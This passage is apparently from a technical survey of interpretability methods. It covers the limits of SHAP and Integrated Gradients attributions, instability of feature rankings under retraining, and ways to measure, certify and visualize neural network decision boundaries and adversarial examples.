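The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include some values of feature j outside the range the user is asking about, as an all-black image or a training set normally does. The class of possible models must also contain functions that follow either behaviour inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly.

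The theorem limits what a user can conclude from SHAP and Integrated Gradients scores, even though both methods satisfy completeness and linearity. Later papers have misdescribed this result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

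The proof changes the model far from the input. Take a model that depends only on feature j, through a function fⱼ. By completeness, the feature's score is

fⱼ(xⱼ) − (average of fⱼ over the baseline)

We can keep fⱼ fixed within δ of xⱼ and attach a straight line outside that range. Changing the line's slope can shift the average over the baseline by any amount without changing the model near the input. The score can therefore take any value, whatever the model does nearby. In particular, we can build one model that rises near the input and one that falls, and choose the lines so that both get a score of 0. A test based on the scores cannot distinguish the two models. If it returns "falls" with probability p, it is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising model with probability 1 − p, so the probabilities of being right that it guarantees in the two cases cannot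 add up to more than 1.

Simple functions can show the same effect without any special construction. Let f(x) = x² − x, let the input be x = 1, and let the baseline be +√0.6 or −√0.6 with equal probability. The output at the input is 0. At both baseline values x² is 0.6, and the −x terms cancel in the average, so the average baseline output is 0.6. Every complete method must therefore give x a score of 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. But the slope at x = 1 is 2 − 1 = +1, so increasing x raises the output even though its score is negative.

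This function belongs to the family a·xⁿ − x, which Bilodeau and colleagues analysed. They drew a from a standard normal distribution and proved that, for suitable baselines, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. With n = 2 and the baseline above, the sign is wrong whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

### Experiments on trained networks

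Training might rarely produce the kind of model that defeats an attribution test. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables, with subjects such as wine, credit approval and abalone, and three were collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. They took 20 test examples from each dataset, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction, and recorded what the output did. They then checked how well the attributions predicted the answers to two questions:

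- *Recourse.* Does raising this feature increase the output more than lowering it? A person who wants a different decision from the model needs to know this.
- *Spurious features.* Does the output vary unusually strongly with this feature, above a threshold that only a fifth of comparison cases exceed? An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark needs to know this.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set each feature to its minimum, but it was often near chance with both. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME did much better than chance on some tabular datasets and no better than chance on others. On the images, every method was near chance. The results were similar for changes of between 1% and 50% of the feature's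 range.

The success of the simpler methods on tables fits the theory. A gradient depends only on the model's behaviour at the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects sensitivity to a feature if the change in that feature is small enough. It can miss the effect of larger changes, as it does in a saturated network.

The image results are harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers sampled only ten pixels at a time. Changing one pixel usually has little effect on an image classifier, and people tend to read heat maps by region. Poor predictions for single pixels don't show that the maps would be as bad at finding influential regions.

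### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a test must succeed on every model in the class, including models that no training run would produce. Bilodeau and colleagues respond that standard statistical tests have to meet the same requirement. The experiments are stronger evidence about what happens in practice, though the networks were small and the results varied between datasets. People can also create the worst case deliberately by building models whose attributions mislead, and Sarpong and Commey cite several demonstrations.

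The Integrated Gradients scores (1/3, 2/3) correctly divide the difference between a silent alarm and one at full volume, and a defender could also fairly say that the method was never meant to predict small changes. But that doesn't justify the way people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. A score near zero can equally come from effects that cancel out, or from the model's behaviour on baseline cases unlike the one in question.

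If the question is clear enough, the user can skip attribution and run the model. Suppose the output can never change more than L times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to detect any change of at least ε while the feature rises by up to δ. Trying n random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and it has

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 5% and ε = 1%, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The user also has to know L, which is rarely easy to find for a large network.

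Choosing a closer baseline also avoids the theorem, which applies only if the baseline extends beyond the range in question. An applicant who asks what an extra £1,000 of income would do can use as the baseline an otherwise identical applicant who earns £1,000 more. Integrated Gradients then attributes the whole difference between the two outputs to income, but the applicant could also get that number by running the model twice. An attribution adds information only when many features change at once and the user wants to divide the effect among them, and the result then depends on the method's rule for dividing it.

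### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Even a faithful attribution may reveal little about what the next version of the model will do. Suppose the two smoke detectors always give the same reading. Then the networks min(1, x₁ + 2·x₂) and min(1, 2·x₁ + x₂) give the same output in every real case, and training could produce either. Integrated Gradients ranks x₂ higher for the first network and x₁ higher for the second.

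Caraker and colleagues published a general version of this problem in May 2026. Their theorem concerns rankings of features by overall importance, for instance by average absolute SHAP value, and considers three requirements:

- *Faithful:* the ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
- *Stable:* the same ranking applies to every model that training could produce.
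- *Complete:* for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

"Complete" here means that the ranking leaves nothing undecided. It has nothing to do with the completeness of attributions, which is about their sum.

The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, training could produce a model f in which j scores higher and a model f′ in which k scores higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose a ranking meets all three requirements. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say j, and because it is stable, it also puts j first for f′. But k scores higher in f′, so a faithful ranking must put k first. Therefore no ranking can meet all three requirements.

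The proof is a few lines long, and Caraker and colleagues have checked it in the proof assistant Lean. The assumption is more substantial, and they derive it for cases where the correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and training is random but treats them alike. Each order is then equally likely, so any fixed ranking of two such features is wrong for half of the models.

Rankings become unstable when features are both correlated and about equally important. In data on 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found three pairs of correlated features, but no pair changed order between models because one feature in each was clearly more important. In breast cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.82 changed order only 2% of the time, while the perimeter and area of the worst cells, which have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, changed order 48% of the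 time.

The paper's numerical predictions need further axioms. For gradient-boosted trees, which add small decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, it predicts that the favoured feature in a correlated pair gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the score of the other, where ρ is their correlation. This assumes that scores are proportional to the number of times the trees split on each feature, and that these counts follow a particular formula. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the measured ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. The Lean proof shows that the formula for this ratio follows from the axioms, but not that real models satisfy them. The paper gives no such formula for neural networks.

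### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 52 of the datasets, or 68%. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in the less common order for that pair. The share of unstable datasets was 35% among those with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

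All of the models were gradient-boosted trees, so the survey doesn't measure how common the problem is in neural networks. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because a borderline pair often goes undetected with 20 models. The paper gives the chance of detecting one as about 60% in some places and 32% in others, apparently because the figures refer to different pairs. In its appendix, the chance is 32% for a pair whose true rate is exactly 10% and 60% for one whose true rate is 15%.

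But the small number of models can also cause errors in the other direction. By the paper's calculation, a pair whose true rate is only 5% still crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time. A dataset with many correlated features has many pairs that could cross it by chance, and one is enough for the dataset to count as unstable. The 68% figure may be too high or too low. Most features in an unstable dataset may also keep their order, so the figure doesn't mean that 68% of rankings are useless.

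Caraker and colleagues tested SHAP rankings of neural networks on only one dataset, the breast cancer data, whose 30 features form 435 pairs. Across 20 small networks, 380 pairs (87%) were unstable, compared with 162 (37%) for gradient-boosted trees. KernelSHAP relies on random sampling, so some of this instability could have been noise in the explanations. When they explained a single network 20 times with different samples, only 47 pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from retraining. They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five random seeds and ranked tokens by the attention they received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of neighbouring pairs. They call this preliminary evidence because attention weights are not SHAP values. Neither test measured how much SHAP rankings change in large networks for images or text.

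### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up complete rankings. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different random seeds and averages each feature's importance across them. Interchangeable features end up with nearly equal averages, and the user reports them as tied. In tests on artificial data, averaging 25 models reduced the rate of order changes within correlated groups to below 1%.

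Real data can require averaging more models. For the perimeter and area of the worst cells, averages of 25 models still disagreed roughly 30% of the time. The paper reports no disagreement at 50, but the researchers had only 50 models of this kind, so there may have been only one average of that size to compute. Their formula suggests about 120 models would be needed.

Averaging also changes what the scores explain. A bank that wants to know which factors generally predict default can use the average, because the order of tied features would probably change the next time it trained the model. An engineer debugging the deployed model needs to know whether that model relies on income or on the ratio of debt to income, and an average over 25 other models can hide the answer. Caraker and colleagues suggest giving the engineer the single model's scores with a warning that retraining may change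 them. Training even a few extra copies of a large language model to average over would usually cost far too much.

### Shapley values and features that play no part

Even exact Shapley values for one fixed function can mislead, so estimation noise and retraining cannot explain every odd attribution. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares these values with logic-based explanations, which are sets of features rather than scores. An *abductive explanation* is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, with no unnecessary members. A *contrastive explanation* is a set of features for which changing only their values can change the prediction, again with no unnecessary members.

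With on/off inputs, the small network's abductive explanations at (1, 1) are {x₁} and {x₂}, and its only contrastive explanation is {x₁, x₂}.

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if no abductive explanation contains it. A feature in no abductive explanation is in no contrastive one either. Their simplest example is a function that outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}. The output does not depend on x₃ when x₁ is 1, yet the Shapley value of x₃ is 1/8. The value is not zero because, when the calculation adds x₃ before x₁, half of the cases it averages over have x₁ = 0, and x₃ determines the output in those cases.

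Irrelevant features can even rank above relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give a function of four features that outputs 1 in any of these cases:

- x₁ and x₂ are both 1.
- x₁ and x₃ are 1 and x₄ is 0.
- x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 1.

At (0, 0, 1, 1) the output is 0, and the abductive explanations are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₄}.

| Feature | Number of abductive explanations containing it | Shapley value |
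|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | −1/8 |
| x₂ | 2 | −1/3 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1/12 |
| x₄ | 1 | 0 |

Ranking the features by the size of their Shapley values would place x₃ above x₄, even though x₃ is irrelevant and fixing x₂ and x₄ is enough to guarantee the output. The Shapley value of x₄ is 0 because fixing x₄ raises the average output in some feature orders and lowers it by the same total amount in others.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with such problems exist for any number of features above two or three. They regard this as a decisive argument against basing explanations on Shapley values. The proof does rule out reading a Shapley value of 0 as "this feature plays no part", or a nonzero one as "this feature helped guarantee the answer", but it does not show how often trained networks behave like these functions. The examples also assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely,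 which is seldom true of real data. And the Shapley value of x₃ is correct as the answer to a different question, since learning that x₃ is 1 raises the expected output when nothing else about the input is known.

The SHAP software adds errors of its own. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its feature rankings with those given by exact Shapley values for 3,200 predictions on six small datasets. The rankings matched completely in only 113 cases.

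Logic-based explanations avoid these problems because they come with a guarantee. A program can find one by fixing every feature, then freeing each in turn and fixing it again if the prediction could change. This takes only one check per feature, but each check must cover every possible combination of values for the free features, which is easy for a small truth table and can be extremely hard for a deep network. Huang and Marques-Silva also propose an importance score that counts how many abductive explanations contain a feature and gives more weight to short ones. An irrelevant feature always scores 0, but calculating the score requires listing all the explanations, and there can be exponentially many.

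The guarantee can also make an explanation less useful, because it has to hold for every value the free features could take, including combinations that never occur in practice. For a photograph, the network must give the same label even if every pixel outside the fixed set is replaced with noise chosen to mislead it. A fixed set that meets this standard may have to include most of the image, and would then give a person little idea of what the network responded to.

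## Locating a decision boundary and measuring its shape

There are many defensible ways to divide credit between x₁ and x₂, but once we choose how to measure distance, the network determines the nearest input with a different label. Finding that input is hard because an image classifier has thousands of input variables and nobody can write its boundary down as a formula.

For two classes i and j, let F(x) = zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x) be the difference between their logits. F is zero on the decision boundary between them.

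The margin of an input is the length of the smallest change that moves it to a boundary. Some researchers use the word for the gap F, which is a different quantity. In the small network, f is 1 at both (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so the gap is 0.5 at both. But the boundary x₁ + 2·x₂ = 0.5 is 1.12 away from (1, 1) and 0.45 away from (0.5, 0.5).

These figures are straight-line distances, written L2. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) also use L∞, the largest change to any one input, and L0, the number of inputs changed. From (1, 1), the nearest boundary point is (0.5, 0) in L2. In L∞ it is (1/6, 1/6), with both inputs reduced by 5/6. The L0 distance is 2, because changing only one detector's reading cannot turn off the alarm. Carlini and Wagner note that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

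### Three ways to reach the boundary

If F is linear, F(x) = w·x + b, the shortest route to the boundary runs along the weights:

r = −F(x)/‖w‖² · w

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies this formula to deep networks, using the gradient in place of w. It takes the step, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes, then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the input crosses the boundary. With many classes, each step goes towards the class whose boundary is closest by this estimate. At (0.3, 0.3) in the small network, the gap is 0.4 and the gradient is (1, 2), so the step is (−0.08, −0.16) and lands exactly on the boundary at (0.22, 0.14). At (1, 1) the method fails on the first step, because the gradient is (0, 0) and the formula divides by zero.

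Penalized optimization looks for a change r that makes the following total small:

c·‖r‖² + loss(x + r)

The loss is high while the network keeps its original answer, and c sets the weight given to distance. The researcher tries several values of c and keeps the closest input that changed the answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used a search of this kind to find the first adversarial examples for deep networks (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). For the small network, let the loss be the amount by which f exceeds 0.5. The total to be minimized is then 0.5 at (1, 1) and 1.25·c at (0.5, 0), so for any c below 0.4 the nearest boundary point gives the lowest total. An optimizer that follows slopes from (1, 1) still won't find that point, because the total is flat there too, so it has to start somewhere else.

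Binary search finds a boundary point using only the network's labels, without slopes. It starts with the input and any point that gets a different label, tests the midpoint, keeps the half of the line segment on which the label changes, and then repeats. Between the input (1, 1) and (0, 0), the first midpoints are (0.5, 0.5), labeled "yes", (0.25, 0.25), labeled "yes", and (0.125, 0.125), labeled "no". The search converges on (1/6, 1/6), which is 1.18 from the input, while the nearest boundary point is 1.12 from it.

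Other methods start from such a crossing and search for one closer to the input. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a random walk along the boundary that approaches the input while staying on the far side. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) estimates the gradient at the crossing, takes a step and runs the binary search again. In the small network, the slopes at (1/6, 1/6) are (1, 2), so a search that has reached the boundary can use slope information that was missing at (1, 1).

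Trained networks also have flat regions. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) trained some networks past the point of best performance on test data, and the computed gradient away from the boundary was often exactly zero.

### Upper and lower bounds on the distance

The margin is no larger than the distance to any input with a different label. A search that finds such an input gives only an upper bound, because it cannot rule out a closer one, and a weak search can give a very loose bound. For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a search called DeepFool to find label-changing perturbations that averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of equal size in every pixel, gave 4.7%, about 25 times as much. Part of that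 gap arose because they ran the fast gradient sign method with one step size for all images, large enough to change the label of 90% of them. DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change either.

Researchers have overestimated some defences because they relied on loose bounds on the distance to the boundary. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities output by a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried, which showed that the boundary was still close and earlier attacks had missed it.

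*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) runs several searches on each image and keeps the shortest distance found, because different searches succeed on different images. It summarizes a network by a curve showing the share of images that keep their correct label under every change up to a given size. Benchmarks usually report one point on this curve, but a network's ranking can depend on which point they report. As the allowed L2 change varied, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved at least five places. The shortest distance found is still an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary, and it could look tight only because every search missed the same nearby points.

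A lower bound requires a proof. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such a proof a certificate, and its validity does not depend on the outcome of any attack. One approach calculates the range of outputs that a neighbourhood of inputs can produce. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies an input if that entire range lies on the correct side of the boundary. If both detectors in the small network can move by up to 0.5 from (1, 1), then x₁ + 2·x₂ stays between 1.5 and 4.5, so f stays at 1 and the answer is certain to remain "yes".

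In deep networks, the calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones. If u lies between 0 and 1, simple interval arithmetic gives u − u a range from −1 to 1, although it is always 0. These errors build up from layer to layer, so an input without a certificate may still be stable. A cruder proof divides the gap at the input by the gap's steepest slope anywhere. The small network's gap at (1, 1) is 0.5 and can shrink by at most √5 ≈ 2.24 per unit of distance, so the margin is at least 0.22. Together with the binary search, this places the margin between 0.22 and 1.18.

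Randomized smoothing can handle much larger networks because it uses only their answers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most frequent label. If that label has probability p, above one half, the smoothed answer cannot change within a distance of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. At (1, 1) with σ = 0.5, the small network says "yes" 98.7% of the time. That corresponds to 2.24 standard deviations and a radius of 1.12, which is exact because this boundary is straight. In practice p comes from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. It also applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network, whose own boundary may be closer.

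### How many directions lead to a nearby boundary

A margin measures the distance to the boundary in only one direction, that of the shortest route. In the small network, the shortest route from (1, 1) runs along (−1, −2), and the only perpendicular direction runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. A photograph can vary in thousands of independent directions, and its margin doesn't show whether the boundary is close in one of them or in many.

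Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this on 100 test images from CIFAR-10, ten from each class, all correctly classified. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. For every image, they proceeded as follows:

1. Use penalized optimization to find the smallest change that alters the label.
2. Find the smallest such change at right angles to all the earlier ones, and repeat until there are 50.
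3. Draw 100 random directions from the space that these changes span, and locate the boundary along each by binary search.

They did this for two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, using one copy of each with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The table shows the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks after changes of a given length along the first and tenth directions. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, alters each number by only 0.009.

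| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarial, 1st direction | Adversarial, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 17% |

In the ordinary network, a change of length 0.5 crosses the boundary in each of the first ten directions for every image. The distance continues to grow slowly and smoothly up to the fiftieth direction, most quickly over the first few. Between the measured directions the boundary usually stays about as close, although in some images it recedes much further. After adversarial training the boundary is several times as far away. (The paper's abstract speaks of distances being reduced, but its measurements show that they grow.)

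The random directions make the boundary look somewhat closer than it is. Paiton and colleagues discarded crossings that would need pixel values below 0 or above 1, and in some cases only about 40% of the directions remained for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. Larger changes are more likely to push pixels outside that range, so the discarded crossings were probably further away than the ones they kept. On handwritten digits, where most pixels are already near 0 or 1, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

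### Curvature

A boundary can be near an image because it is a broad, flat wall or because a thin spike reaches towards the image. Curvature distinguishes the two. At a boundary point, let n be the gradient of F scaled to length 1, which points straight out of the boundary. The shape operator s records how n turns as one moves along the boundary in a direction v:

s(v) = −(rate of change of n in direction v)

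In certain directions v, n turns only towards or away from v. The rates of turning in these directions are the principal curvatures. They are all 0 for a flat boundary, such as the small network's, and, up to sign, all 1/r for a sphere of radius r. For images of 3,072 numbers, the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point.

The calculation needs second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack because their boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at creases. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with a smooth substitute for ReLU, which hardly changed accuracy. They also tested their formula on spheres, where it was almost exact. A formula from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli was often wrong by orders of magnitude. One from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues came much closer. Its average error in every test was exactly what one extra curvature value of 0 would cause,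 so its other values may well have been right.

On 50 images, the boundary was more curved near adversarial examples than between two ordinary test images. It was also more curved within the directions found by the search than within random ones. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, especially close to the images. This agrees with earlier evidence that networks with more curved boundaries are easier to fool.

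Paiton and colleagues also recorded which class lay on the other side of the boundary in each of the 50 directions. They measured the variety of classes by entropy, which is 0 if every direction leads to the same class. In ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes, for example from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, and lowered it for birds and ships. In WideResNet-70, it raised the entropy for only six. They conclude that after adversarial training, the neighbouring classes are less informative about which categories resemble each other. However, the changes that move an image across the boundary can look more meaningful. For example, the adversarially trained network classified a ship as a car only after the change added something like wheels.

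Training method affected the distance to the boundary more than architecture did. The two ordinary networks had nearly identical distances. Of the two adversarially trained networks, WideResNet-70 had a somewhat more distant boundary, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between either network and its ordinary counterpart. The comparison covers two closely related convolutional designs, with one training run for each combination of design and training method, so it may not extend to transformers.

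### What the measurements imply about adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds. Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019 that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. The new measurements contradict both accounts, since an isolated pocket or a spike would not be close to the input in 50 perpendicular directions, with the distance growing smoothly between them. The measurements support the view that adversarial examples fill large connected regions, a view that Paiton and colleagues trace to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and other papers.

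The older account is still partly right, because adversarial examples can be plentiful and still be hard to find by chance. On average, only 1.6% of a random change's squared length lies within fifty directions out of 3,072. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly when noise had made them hardly readable, while far smaller adversarial changes fooled it every time.

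A flat decision boundary can still be close to an input. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that linear classifiers, which have flat boundaries, have adversarial examples too. For a linear F, the L∞ distance to the boundary is |F(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 weights of 0.01, that sum is about 31, so changing every pixel by 0.01 can shift F(x) by about 0.31. Flatness alone therefore can't protect an adversarially trained network; its boundary must also be farther from the inputs.

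Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks for five more passes through the data, using images with small changes made by DeepFool. The average margin rose by about 50% for digits and 40% for one CIFAR-10 network. Training on the larger changes made by the fast gradient sign method sometimes reduced the margin, perhaps because some of those changes turned one digit into another. The researchers also measured margins with DeepFool, so the results may favour networks trained on its examples.

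Making a boundary less susceptible to attack often lowers ordinary accuracy, as in the table, where it falls from 95% to 91%. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that this loss can be unavoidable, but leaves open whether its theory explains why neural networks are so sensitive in particular directions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a boundary that avoids a whole ball around every training image may have to be more complex than an ordinary one. This is compatible with the flatter boundaries in the measurements, because they describe only the surroundings of individual images.

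### The volume of the boundary

Curvature is measured at each point of a boundary, but the boundary's total size within a region is a single number. Burfitt and colleagues call this size the boundary's volume and estimate it using a result Hermann Weyl published in 1939, which implies that the volume of a thin layer around a smooth surface is roughly the layer's thickness times the surface's area. The small network's boundary crosses the unit square from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.25), a length of 0.56. A layer extending 0.01 to each side covers about 1.1% of the square. If the length were unknown, it could be estimated by sampling random points in the square and dividing the fraction that fall inside the layer by the layer's thickness, 0.02.

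For trained networks, Burfitt and colleagues drew 100,000 random points and counted those whose label the fast gradient sign method could change within a tiny distance. They sampled two regions, one around the training images and one around boundary points found by binary search between images of different classes. The attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the result is a lower bound on the volume of the thin layer around the boundary.

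They trained small networks on three image datasets while varying dropout, which randomly switches off a share of units during training. In convolutional networks, the boundary's volume near the training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. Its volume between classes generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving, so a smaller boundary is not better in every region.

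Fully connected networks, which ignore the layout of an image, followed no single pattern. On handwritten digits, the volume near the training images was again lowest around the best accuracy. On pictures of clothing, that volume fell as dropout increased, and the best accuracy coincided with a maximum of the volume between classes. On CIFAR-10, three small peaks in accuracy coincided with three minima of the volume between classes, though the data were noisy. Burfitt and colleagues observe that the best accuracy always falls near a turning point of one measure or the other. This regularity is weak, because a match is easy to find by chance when there are two measures and either a maximum or a minimum counts.

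### Distances are not reasons

None of these measurements depends on how a network reaches its answer. The linear function x₁ + 2·x₂ with the same threshold has the same boundary as the small network, and so the same margins, curvature and volume. Yet at (1, 1), a small change in smoke changes the linear function's output but not the small network's. Likewise, a classifier that recognises a dog and one that recognises the watermark on the dog's photograph could have equal margins.

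The nearest boundary point seems more informative, since it shows which inputs would have to change, but it depends on the units. From (1, 1) the nearest point is (0.5, 0), which suggests reducing the second detector's reading to zero and halving the first's. If the second detector reports smoke as a percentage instead of a fraction, its changes count for a hundred times as much. With negative smoke ruled out, the nearest point is then (0, 0.25) in the original units, which suggests reducing the first detector's reading to zero and the second's to a quarter. The alarm behaves the same way in both cases, so anyone who uses a boundary point to explain a decision, as in a counterfactual explanation, has to justify their choice of distance measure.

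For photographs, the usual distance measures don't show whether a change matters to people. In one of Paiton and colleagues' examples, a change of length 1.12 makes a ship look like a car at first glance, but a horse still clearly looks like a horse after a change of length 1.2.

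## Pictures of decision boundaries

The small network has two inputs, so one drawing can show its whole decision boundary, the line x₁ + 2·x₂ = 0.5. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, but a drawing can show only two dimensions. Researchers either take a flat slice through the input space and colour each point by the network's prediction, or reduce the data to two dimensions.

### Slices through the space of images

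Three photographs p, q and r define a slice. Every point on it has the form

p + a·(q − p) + b·(r − p)

for some numbers a and b, so the network can classify it directly. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, plot slices like this for CIFAR-10. They make the second direction perpendicular to the first, so distances on the slice are correct as long as both axes use the same scale. The colours are correct too, since each is the network's actual answer at that point. But most of the points are blends, such as a faint frog over a faint aeroplane, which no camera would produce.

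A slice can also make the boundary look farther away than it is. If we slice the small network's input space through (1, 1) by changing only x₁, the boundary appears 2.5 away from that point, although the nearest boundary point is 1.12 away. A slice parallel to the boundary wouldn't show it at all.

A slice can also make one region look like several. Two islands of "ship" may join up outside the slice, just as a cut through a doughnut can leave two separate discs, so the number of islands is poor evidence for the number of regions in the full space. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight lines between pairs of correctly classified ship photographs and found that 89% stayed within the "ship" class. Curved paths might have connected the other 11% of pairs without leaving the class. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions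 in Image Classifiers* (2026) tests a stronger property, whether a closed loop of images with one label can be filled in with a patch of images that all have that label. The search succeeded for every loop sampled in several pretrained classifiers, but it checked only a finite number of points on each patch, so images between those points could have a different label.

Somepalli and colleagues use real photographs because slices through images with shuffled pixels were nearly uniform, often with one class filling most of the picture. They also prove that a network whose output changes slowly enough must be almost constant over most of the input space. By their formula, if the slope never exceeds 0.09 per unit of distance, a random image of 3,072 numbers has a better than 99.9% chance of an output within 0.1 of the median. However, ordinary image networks often change their answer within a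 distance of 0.25, which requires far steeper slopes. The formula guarantees very little for such networks, so the nearly uniform slices are better evidence than the proof.

Other slices start from one photograph and follow chosen directions. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) averages the gradient of the loss over 10 noisy copies of the image, uses that as one axis and a perpendicular direction as the other, and colours a grid of 41 × 41 points. It clips out-of-range pixels to the nearest valid value, which keeps every point a possible image but bends the slice, so distances on the plot are no longer exact where clipping occurs. Paiton and colleagues keep the slice flat and shade the invalid part. One of their axes follows an adversarial direction, and the slice also contains the most distant boundary point they found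 among their samples for that image. Distances on their plots are exact, but the directions are deliberately extreme, so readers shouldn't take the plots as typical of the image's surroundings.

### Projections and exact plots

A projection gives every data point a position in two dimensions and colours it by the network's answer. t-SNE, a common method, is designed to keep close neighbours together. Unlike a slice, a projection can cover a whole dataset. But Paiton and colleagues point out that different inputs can land in the same place, that distances change, and that a position on the plot can't be converted back into an input. Projecting the small network's inputs onto x₁ alone puts (0, 0), a "no", on top of (0, 1), a "yes". A boundary drawn between the dots is also a guess, because the empty space between them doesn't correspond to particular inputs that the network could classify.

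Slices have a less obvious source of error. Researchers usually classify a grid of points, and anything narrower than the gaps in the grid can go unnoticed. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, avoid the grid by computing the boundary exactly, up to the computer's rounding. Their method works for networks built from piecewise-linear steps such as ReLU:

1. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the slice. Together these lines cut the slice into polygons.
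2. Within one polygon the first layer is a linear function, so each unit in the second layer also switches along a straight line there. These lines cut the polygon into smaller ones.
3. After the last hidden layer, the whole network is linear on each polygon. Setting the two classes' logits equal gives a straight piece of the boundary, or shows that the polygon contains none.

The small network has one ReLU, which switches along the line x₁ + 2·x₂ = 1. Below that line, f = x₁ + 2·x₂, so the decision boundary, where f = 0.5, is the line x₁ + 2·x₂ = 0.5. Above the switching line, f = 1, so there is no boundary there.

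The number of polygons can grow with the square of the number of lines. For an untrained network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, a deep image classifier with 138 million parameters, SplineCam took about 7 minutes to find 1,000 regions. It can't compute exact regions for a standard transformer, because softmax isn't piecewise linear.

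An exact plot also provides points that lie precisely on the boundary, which researchers can display as images. Some points on one classifier's boundary between the digits 2 and 3 clearly looked like a 3, so Humayun and colleagues suspect that the boundary is in the wrong place there. The method is exact only within the slice and does not show whether two regions meet outside it.

### Comparing a network with its retrained copies

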